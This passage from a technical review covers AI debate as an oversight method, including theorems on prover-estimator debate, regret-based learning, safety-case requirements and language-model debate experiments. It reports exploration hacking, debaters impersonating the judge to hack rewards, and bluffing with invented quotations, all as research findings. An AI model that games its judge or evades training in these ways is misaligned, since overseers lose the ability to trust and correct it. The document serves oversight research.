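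Their main theorem shows that two networks with p weights each can reach an approximate equilibrium against opponents with about ε·√p weights, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor. The square root appears because handling opponents with m weights takes a mixture of about m/ε² networks of m weights each, or m²/ε² weights in total. If the two networks have 8 billion weights each and ε = 0.1, the opponents can have only about 9,000. The theorem therefore guarantees very little about two equally large networks that train against each other.

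The theorem also covers only fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next, and their randomness must come from a single number. It does not cover transformers. In an experiment slightly beyond the theorem's scope, Gidel and colleagues trained two small networks, each with 16 random inputs, on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide equal armies among several battlefields. With three battlefields, the networks learned to avoid the splits that are easiest to exploit, such as sending the whole army to one battlefield.

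The bound on K is a worst case, and some games need no mixture. In prover-estimator debate, if Alice has a sturdy argument, a single honest strategy earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against every Bob.

An equilibrium doesn't have to be honest. In the older protocol, where Bob has to pick the false subclaim, two polynomial-time debaters can reach an equilibrium in which Alice makes the obfuscated argument about prime factors. She wins nearly every time, and Bob cannot compute a better reply.

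### Honesty at the Stackelberg equilibrium

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that prover-estimator debate rules out such equilibria under certain conditions. In an *α-approximate* Stackelberg equilibrium, Bob can gain at most α by replying differently to Alice, and Alice can gain at most α by committing to something else. The theorem says that in every such equilibrium Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that:

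- α is below ε/ρ^(d+1);
- Bob's class contains the circuits from the soundness theorem, with η = ε/ρ^(d+1);
- one strategy in Alice's class can answer all the subclaims, and her argument is ρ-stable, each on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions.

The proof compares Alice's payoff in the equilibrium with what she would get by being honest. Honesty would give her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If she is wrong on a fraction γ of the questions, some Bob limits her payoff to (1 − γ + ε)/ρ^(d+1), and the Bob in the equilibrium does at most α worse than that. Alice's own payoff is at most α below what honesty would give her. Therefore γ is less than 5ε. Of this, 2ε comes from questions where the honest argument may fail, ε from Bob's imperfect probabilities, and 2ε from the fact that both players only approximately optimise.

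With ρ = 2, d = 4 and ε = 1%, the quantity ε/ρ^(d+1) is about 0.0003. To guarantee that the trained Alice is right 95% of the time, her class must contain a network that gets all 121 claims in the tree right on 99.97% of questions. If that network's errors are independent, it can be wrong about any given claim only about once in 390,000 cases. Bob's circuit may need about 2.5 × 10¹¹·n gates, again ignoring the constant. Training must also bring both debaters within 0.0003 of their best payoffs. For measuring one pair's average payoff that precisely with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 110 million debates.

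Alice has to commit first because only she can choose a strategy that works without knowing her opponent's. Bob's probabilities must match the truth on average over the positions that come up in debates, and Alice's strategy determines which positions those are. If Bob committed first, Alice could steer the debate towards positions where his probabilities are wrong.

For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her. They point out that the gap between honest and dishonest payoffs must also be large enough to learn from. In the older protocol, a Bob who picks subclaims at random may expose a lie only once in q^d debates, which is 81 in this example. For prover-estimator debate, they estimate that a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, here 16.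 That may be optimistic, because the honest payoff is only 1/32. If payoffs vary by about 1 from one debate to the next, detecting a difference that small takes on the order of 1,000 debates.

### Learning by repeated play

Theorists usually measure learning in games by *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done over T rounds by always using the single action that was best in hindsight. In a zero-sum game, if both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

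This guarantee is about the average over all rounds. In matching pennies, two learners can keep switching between heads and tails forever while their averages approach one half. The result of training would then be a mixture of all the networks from training, and the last one might be easy to beat. The Stackelberg theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't directly apply to this mixture, because Alice commits to one function in that theorem.

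In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), Chen, Chen and colleagues ask how to keep regret low when the actions are pieces of text. There are N = 2ⁿ possible replies of n bits, too many for any algorithm to go through when n is in the hundreds or thousands. The paper therefore assumes an oracle that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far.

Even with an exact oracle, an efficient algorithm in general still has regret of order √N. One reason is that exact best replies are predictable, so a player of matching pennies who always gives the best reply to the past can lose every round. Adding random noise to the score of every action before choosing the best helps. An older algorithm, *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, does this with one call to the oracle per round, and its expected regret is of order √(T·ln N).

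A player needs about ln N/0.1² rounds, ignoring constants, to bring the regret per round down to 0.1. For replies of 1,000 bits, this is about 69,000 rounds, assuming the game is the same every time. If the question changes from round to round, an action has to be a complete strategy, such as a network. For the 8-billion-weight class, the formula gives about 9 trillion rounds. In each round, the oracle has to find the best network against all the opponent's earlier networks, which the theory counts as one step but which amounts to a full training run.

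Chen and colleagues also gave an algorithm that keeps *internal regret* low. Internal regret is what a player would have gained by replacing one action with another every time they played it. Earlier methods took time proportional to N or N² per round, while theirs takes time polynomial in T. Low internal regret leads to a stronger kind of equilibrium in games that aren't zero-sum, but debate only needs the ordinary kind. Chen and colleagues also ran small experiments with AI debaters, where they added noise in two ways, which improved the outcome in some settings. These results support the use of noise but don't show that debate training converges.

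Lechner and colleagues say that a 2025 follow-up, *The Hidden Game Problem* by Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, uses the same framework, with a fixed payoff table, an optimisation oracle and efficient low-regret strategies. They note that both papers assume the equilibrium answer is correct and that neither requires the debaters to find out how the judge decides.

### Learning what the judge accepts

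In Lechner and colleagues' theory, the debaters know only a set of possible judges. In each round they get a new question, Alice gives an answer, both sides argue, and the judge announces a verdict. Alice makes a mistake if her answer is false, but nobody ever tells the debaters the true answers.

Debaters who only try to limit their worst-case losses may learn nothing. Suppose the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and Alice has a strong argument, after which the judge rules for the truth whatever Bob says, and a weak one, after which the judge believes Bob. Suppose also that Bob always agrees with Alice. This meets the worst-case standard, because he would lose every round anyway if Alice gave the true answer with the strong argument. Alice picks her first answer and argument at random, so with probability 1/4 she starts with the false answer and the weak argument. Bob agrees,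 she wins, and she never changes her answer or argument. The expected number of mistakes in T rounds is therefore at least T/4.

Lechner and colleagues propose that debaters minimise regret instead. Regret doesn't count the rounds that Bob could not have won. Bob then contradicts Alice whenever that can work, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In general, the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets.

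Regret can still be too weak a standard. In another of their examples, the judge ignores the arguments on one special question and announces the truth. On all other questions the answer is "no", but to win against a good Bob, Alice must guess which of two arguments the judge prefers, which varies by question. If every question is new, she loses half the rounds whatever she does, so every strategy has worst-case regret of at least T/2. A strategy that guesses the answer to the special question every time it comes up therefore counts as optimal, although it makes T/2 mistakes if every round asks that question. Cooperative debaters, who share the goal of avoiding mistakes, get the special question wrong at most once.

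Adversarial debaters can learn in such a case, though they can also meet the worst-case standard without learning. An Alice who remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret and gets that question wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues describe learning here as impossible for adversarial debaters, but their proof doesn't show that.

For cooperative debaters, Lechner and colleagues found a quantity, the *debate learning dimension*, that equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee. This theory assumes that the debaters share a goal. In real training, a reward has to produce that shared goal, and the true answers aren't available to compute the reward. If both debaters were rewarded whenever the judge agreed with Alice, Bob would have no reason to expose her lies.

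### What wrong verdicts do to learning

A few corrupted verdicts can cause many more mistakes. In one construction with 40 possible arguments, either the answer is "no", or it is "yes" and exactly one of the arguments convinces the judge. Cooperative debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they learn the answer within 20 rounds. If they alternate between answering "yes" and "no" until then, they make at most 10 mistakes.

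Suppose the judge now wrongly says "no" the first 100 times the convincing argument comes up. The debaters must try each argument 101 times before ruling it out. If the truth is "yes" and they answer "no" until an argument succeeds, the 100 wrong verdicts lead to about 1,000 wrong answers on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each round, k corrupted labels cause little more than k mistakes when k is large. For debates with k wrong verdicts and dimension d, the best general guarantee that Lechner and colleagues give is at most 16kd mistakes on average.

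Wrong verdicts can also make learning impossible. In a second construction, all questions have the same answer, and a random pair of arguments leads to the right verdict three quarters of the time. Debaters who follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. But if a random third of the verdicts are made wrong, and the rest are still right three quarters of the time, then exactly half of all verdicts are right. The verdicts then contain no information about the answer, and the debaters keep getting half of all questions wrong, however long they continue.

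Both constructions use errors that do as much harm as possible. If only 1% of the verdicts in the second were wrong, about 74% would still be right, and the debaters would learn almost as fast as before.

### Could ordinary training produce Bob?

The Bob in the soundness theorem exists, but the known construction needs the true answers. The result of Błasiok and colleagues about large networks suggests another way to find him, because their condition on predictors is almost the condition that Bob has to meet. Let f(x) be the probability a network gives for a question x, and let y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 otherwise. An *auditor* is a function c that looks at x and f(x) and returns a number between −1 and 1. The network is *multicalibrated* if, for every auditor in some class, the average of

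c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))

is at most γ in size. This is the formula for Alice's reward at the last step of prover-estimator debate, where c is 1 if she calls Bob's probability too low, −1 if she calls it too high, and 0 otherwise. If Bob is multicalibrated against networks of Alice's size, no such Alice can gain more than γ from the human judgement.

Błasiok and colleagues proved that minimising the squared error is enough to achieve this at most sizes, because an auditor who earns an average of β also shows how to reduce the squared error by at least β². Suppose Bob gives every claim a probability of 0.6, and Alice says "too low" on half of the claims, 80% of which are true in that half. She earns 0.1 on average. If Bob raises his probability on those claims to 0.7, his squared error falls by 0.015, which is more than the guaranteed 0.01.

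Engineers routinely minimise prediction error, and a single Bob trained this way would withstand every Alice of a given size. But several obstacles make this method hard to use in a debate.

Bob needs to know y during training, and people can supply it only for the small questions at the bottom of the tree. For the larger claims, the protocol only compares Bob's probabilities with each other. The theorem therefore provides a Bob for the last step but not for the earlier rounds.

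It also assumes a fixed distribution of questions, whereas Alice chooses the subclaims. If she changes how she chooses, Bob has to train again.

Bob may also have to be far larger than Alice. In the debate with ρ = 2 and d = 4, the soundness proof requires that Alice gain no more than about 0.00016 from each test. At this tolerance, the number of exceptional sizes for auditors with k nodes may be as high as 41 million times k, so the theorem guarantees only that some network up to 41 million times Alice's size is a suitable Bob. Błasiok and colleagues can avoid the exceptional sizes by adding a small penalty for every node, but the limit on Bob's size stays the same. With a tolerance of 0.1, Bob would need to be at most about 100 times Alice's size, but 0.1 is three times what an honest Alice earns in the whole debate.

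Training would also have to come within about 10⁻⁸ of the lowest possible squared error. Błasiok and colleagues assume unlimited data and computing power and prove nothing about gradient descent, the method engineers use. They warn against taking the theorem to mean that such calibration is automatic.

### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They planned to train the agent with prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished at the time. One of their main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could do better with different weights. They divide it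 into three parts:

| Claim | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| An efficient pair of models at such an equilibrium exists | a proof that Bob needs only polynomially more computation than Alice |
| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | further training brings little improvement, and the answers look reasonable |
| This local equilibrium is also an approximate global one | guarantees that the models have explored enough, which nobody yet knows how to obtain |

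The soundness and completeness theorems now support the existence claim for problems that meet their conditions. Buhl and colleagues still considered it unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters. They mentioned that such algorithms can solve leader-follower games given as a table, but called this weak evidence because debate isn't such a game. They also suspected that training may take a long time, because a model may know something by rule of thumb that takes a huge tree of arguments to justify.

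Evidence that training has converged, such as flat reward curves, is easy to collect but doesn't distinguish good equilibria from bad ones. Reward curves are also flat when Bob always agrees with Alice, because training can't reinforce successful contradictions if he never tries to contradict her.

A model might avoid such attempts on purpose, to keep training from changing it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and think it is the main reason training might stop at the wrong equilibrium, though they say this is mostly a hunch. One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, he was probably already close to his best reply, which is one of the two conditions for a Stackelberg equilibrium. But the test can only detect better replies that further training can find, so a Bob who avoids exploring would pass it. They also propose having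 a trusted model make many attempts at each move and keep the best, to estimate how much reward the debaters have missed. How close reinforcement learning comes to an equilibrium is a question for experiments.

Even if the argument succeeded, the agent would still make errors. An agent that gets 5% of 1,000 actions wrong takes 50 bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each is as harmful as it could be. They therefore restrict the agent to settings where serious harm takes more bad actions than that, and they keep training it during use so that its error rate doesn't rise. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

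### Other kinds of limited players

All these results assume limits on what the players can compute or represent. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, asks whether other models of bounded rationality would give debate different equilibria.

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. In the usual version, the odds of choosing the better of two options are e^(λD), where D is the difference in payoff and λ measures how sharply the player responds to it. Suppose Alice can either always be honest, which earns 0.031, or always lie, which earns almost nothing. With λ = 10, she would choose an option 99% of the time if it were worth half a point more than the alternative, but she would be honest only 58% of the time. To be honest 99% of the time, she would need a λ of about 150.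 The designers could get the same result by multiplying all payoffs by 15, but the random differences between debates would grow by the same factor.

The result could also change if each step of computation reduced a player's payoff, as it does for Fortnow and Santhanam's players. If computing the honest strategy reduced Alice's payoff by 0.04 more than computing a dishonest one, she would do better to lie, even against the Bob from the soundness theorem.

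## Experiments with language-model debaters

The theorems about prover-estimator debate assume that Bob is close to his best reply, that Alice knows the answers to her subclaims, and that the judge answers small questions correctly. Experiments with language models can test how closely real debaters meet these assumptions. Most such experiments use much simpler rules, in which one model gives an answer, another criticises it, and a judge rules on the whole exchange.

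### Training a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models to play prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They wanted to test the assumption that training brings the two debaters close to the equilibrium in the theory.

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Each debate starts from the claim that a particular answer is correct. The prover and the estimator then work down through its subclaims. When a subclaim is simple enough, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash) checks it several times, and the majority verdict replaces a human judgement.

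Both debaters start as copies of the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters and then train separately. After every batch of debates, the estimator learns to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the stronger model's verdicts. The prover learns by reinforcement, with one update for every five to the estimator, in line with the advice of Brown-Cohen and colleagues to let Bob adapt first. The prover's reward rises when it finds subclaims that the estimator has misjudged and when its subclaims lead to the right answer. A penalty keeps the prover close to the original Llama model.

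Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 without improving. The prover hardly moved from its starting policy, and its average reward was mostly negative. Results were similar with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, where the estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating and the prover's reward stayed near zero. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days and 200 gigabytes of GPU memory.

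A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run shows two of the problems. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and its next subclaim had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt included the passage.

### Is the mismatch structural?

The set-up differs from the theorems in several ways:

| | Theorems | Guan and Hou |
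|---|---|---|
| Bob's size | a circuit that can run Alice many times | the same as Alice's |
| What Bob learns from | the proof builds him from the true answers | a stronger model's verdicts on subclaims |
| What Alice knows | the answers to all subclaims | often too little to state a relevant subclaim |
| Depth of the tree | any | shallow |
| Arguments with hidden flaws | the soundness theorem covers them | no test |

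Some of these differences make Bob's task harder and others make it easier. An estimator the same size as Alice can't carry out the construction in the soundness proof. But it learned from labels that wouldn't exist for questions that no available model can answer. It didn't improve even with these labels, which suggests that the model had trouble with the passages themselves, before any strategic problem arose.

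The completeness theorem also gives no guarantee for a prover that can't answer its own subclaims, so a low reward for such a prover is compatible with the theory. However, the rewards in the experiment do not follow the theorem's formula.

Guan and Hou nevertheless call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity". In their view, good incentives at an equilibrium do not produce a signal that gradient-based training can follow. They support this by matching each assumption with a measurement: the estimator's calibration did not improve, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, the prover did not adapt, and the stronger model's verdicts led to noisy rewards.

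These measurements show that the assumptions failed, but not why. The failure may have more ordinary causes, such as the limitations that Guan and Hou list, which include small models, little computing power, shallow trees and no direct training in how to split a claim. The training schedule may be another cause, because the prover received only about 20 updates in 100 rounds, one every five, and the penalty pulled it back towards its starting point each time. A run this short is weak evidence of where a much longer one would end.

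Guan and Hou also claim in the abstract that the debaters converge to strategies that exploit the estimator or to uninformative equilibria, but the prover hardly changed, so it did not converge to a new strategy. They describe two baselines, a model that answers directly and the older debate in which a challenger picks the subclaim, but report no results for either. The experiment therefore can't show that prover-estimator debate is harder to train than the alternatives.

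A structural mismatch would be easier to recognise if both debaters were already competent. Guan and Hou propose to build this competence in stages. They would first use final claims that a program can check. They would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, train the prover against this fixed estimator, and then train both together. Tests with hidden flaws would come last.

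### A training run that did improve answers

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models and a simpler game. Alice solves a competition-style mathematics problem, Bob writes a short critique, and a judge decides whether her final answer is right. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both debaters with shared weights, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. The judge votes eight times on each debate. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The experimenters used the true answers only to measure the results, not to set the rewards.

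The experiment tests whether self-play between equally large debaters settles on good answers when the judge is weaker than they are. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was as follows:

| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| the judge alone | 72.6% |
| the judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| the true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. Accuracy after the peak matters more in practice, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the true answers are unknown. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak.

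Kenton and colleagues also looked for signs of an equilibrium by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob until about 40% of the way through training. After that they saw no consistent improvement, and they saw no clear cycles. This is evidence that training had settled, but all the Bobs came from the same run. Buhl and colleagues propose freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob, which would be a more thorough search for a better reply.

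Bob did not learn to always agree with Alice, which is a danger in the theory of Lechner and colleagues. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. But he was not honest either. He learned to attack correct solutions by quibbling over the wording of the problem, even when his prompt told him to confirm them.

Bob's critiques also needed a word limit, which was between 50 and 150 words in the main runs. In preliminary runs without one, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. In the completeness theorem, the judge never errs, so an honest Alice keeps her guaranteed payoff even against the largest Bob. If the judge can be misled, giving Bob more strategies can make true answers lose.

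A further test used a much weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed often and invented quotations. Letting Alice reply to his critique raised her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge, though her replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train Bob against fixed solutions. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth, so a debater can know the answer and still lack a winning argument for it.

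### Networks as players in *Neural Interactive Proofs*

The judge stayed fixed in these experiments. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) instead treat the judge, or verifier, as another network that must learn its role from labelled examples. They define each player's strategies by a finite number of parameters, so choosing a strategy means choosing weights. This strategy class is close to the one Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, but it also covers the verifier.

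The main theorem concerns a game in which one verifier and one prover exchange several messages. Let a be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim, and b its highest error rate on any false one. The verifier tries to minimise a + b. The prover tries to minimise a − b, so its best outcome is for the verifier to accept every claim. A verifier that always accepts has a = 0 and b = 1, and one that tosses a coin has a = b = 1/2. Both give a sum of 1, so the messages are useful only if the verifier can get below 1.

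Hammond and Adam-Day call a pair of prover and verifier strategies *valid* if the verifier is complete with the pair's prover and sound against every prover, with error rates that add up to less than 1. They prove that, if any valid pair exists, a pair is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. The verifier commits first because it has to be sound against every possible reply, whereas in prover-estimator debate Alice commits first.

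The theorem shows that completeness and soundness can be properties of an equilibrium among networks, but training may still fail to find such an equilibrium. Gradient-based methods usually reach only local equilibria. The theorem also concerns the worst possible input, while training on examples normally reduces the average error. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a low average error is enough under certain regularity conditions, which don't always hold. Another option is to train an adversary to look for the inputs on which the verifier does worst.

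The experiments compared several protocols on two tasks. In the first, the verifier has to decide whether two small graphs, each with about ten points, have the same pattern of connections. In the second, it has to decide whether a Python program meets its specification. Half of the programs contain a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o mini the verifiers, and both were trained for eight rounds.

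| Protocol | Problems it can settle in theory | Graphs | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one prover, one message | NP | no gain | modest gain |
| debate between two provers | PSPACE | no gain | modest gain |
| one prover, several messages | PSPACE | nearly perfect | gain of around 11% |
| two provers who can't communicate | NEXP | no gain | gain of around 11% |

Debate did worse than the conversation with a single prover on both tasks, although the two have the same power in theory. Part of the explanation is a simple strategy for the graph task, in which the verifier names a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. It isn't available in the one-message protocol, where the verifier can't ask questions.

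The training method also affected the ranking. On the program task, the verifier in debates rejected too many correct programs. Training strengthened this bias because each round used only the debates in which the verifier had guessed right. Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced some of its guesses with the true labels, in a proportion that changed during training. With this change, debate did particularly well by another measure, the share of programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts.

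The graph-task experiments also varied the verifier's width and number of layers, which tests how the size of its strategy class matters. Larger verifiers did better. The advantage of a trained prover over one that sent random messages was greatest when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone but large enough to learn how to question the prover.

### When the debaters are stronger than the judge

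Most experiments on capability gaps study the gap between the debaters and the judge, with the same model arguing both sides. In the 2024 studies, the results depended heavily on what the judge could see. Khan and colleagues found gains when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, while other researchers found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used a hidden text and found that judges became more accurate as debaters trained.

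In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured such gaps with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win ten times as often as it loses. The researchers gave each of the 13 models in their debates separate ratings as a debater and as a judge, and compared both with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. The debates had three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

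The experiment tests the hope that more capable debaters aren't better at deceiving. On three datasets, models with a higher general rating were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, the judge and debater ratings both changed little as the general rating rose. The debater ratings were flat partly because, in this design, a stronger model also argues more strongly for the truth. The results don't show what happens when only the dishonest side gets stronger.

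Engels and colleagues also estimated how likely oversight is to succeed when the overseen system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's. They estimated 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for the next best of their four games. But a judge who picks sides at random is right half the time in debate, so 51.7% is hardly better than chance. The estimate is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart.

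Elasky and colleagues asked whether a wider gap makes debate more useful. One model proposes an answer, a second copy of the model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the first model defends its answer without a critic. The gains in the table are in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

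| Debaters | Judge | Tasks debaters solve alone | Tasks judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The top three pairs worked on programming problems and the other two on visual logic puzzles. The gains in the second and third rows could be due to chance. A gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, because that gap is wider in the second row than in the first. A simpler prompt also halved the gain in the first row to 7.3 points, so the results depend on how the prompt is worded.

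Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, from only five pairs, that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of merely summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate did not help. Where it did help, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. The experiment tests whether Bob can show the judge a flaw that the judge can check. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds mathematics problems and says that the judge must also have a certain minimum ability.

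*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human judges as well as AI ones. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser who argued for one answer did not help. Results with AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. The human judges ruled on whole debates, which is harder than answering the small final questions in the theorems, but their accuracy was still far below that of the infallible oracle.

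### When one debater is stronger than the other

The theorems about prover-estimator debate concern a different gap, the one between Alice and Bob. *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) describes tournaments in which models of different strength debated each other. Six of seven judges ranked the four debaters in the same order, with Mistral Large first and the much smaller Mistral 7B last. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B itself, could hardly tell them apart. The stronger debater thus tends to win with most judges. For oversight, however, we need to know how often the weaker debater wins when it argues for the correct answer, and a ranking by total wins doesn't measure that.

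Arcadia Alignment, a research group, varied each debater's effort separately. It used *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes n answers and submits the one that scores best, as a cheap substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and a weaker model judged the results. Each question took about 52,500 calls to the debater and cost about $500.

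The number n controls how strongly a debater optimises. If n is 1, the best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected. If n is 10, its chance is 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%. The researchers could therefore strengthen either Alice or Bob without strengthening the other.

On some programming problems, selecting Alice's solutions by the judge's score alone made her win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critique from Bob removed this effect. Choosing the strongest of his critiques instead of a random one made almost no further difference on programming problems, logic puzzles or formal proofs. This suggests that debate may sometimes work without the assumption that Bob's reply is close to his best. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the results were too uncertain to rule out a small benefit from choosing the strongest critique. The debaters also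 had their reasoning turned off, so Bob often listed several false flaws before he found a real one.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about training. In their preliminary experiments, a fixed Bob did no better than no Bob, and they consider it essential to train him along with Alice. The two results may be compatible. Best-of-n selection treats each question separately and can only choose among answers that the model already gives. Training can teach Alice to use the same trick everywhere, such as impersonating the judge, if it works for almost every question. A fixed Bob may therefore be good enough for comparing ten solutions but unable to counter an Alice who has practised against him for thousands of debates.
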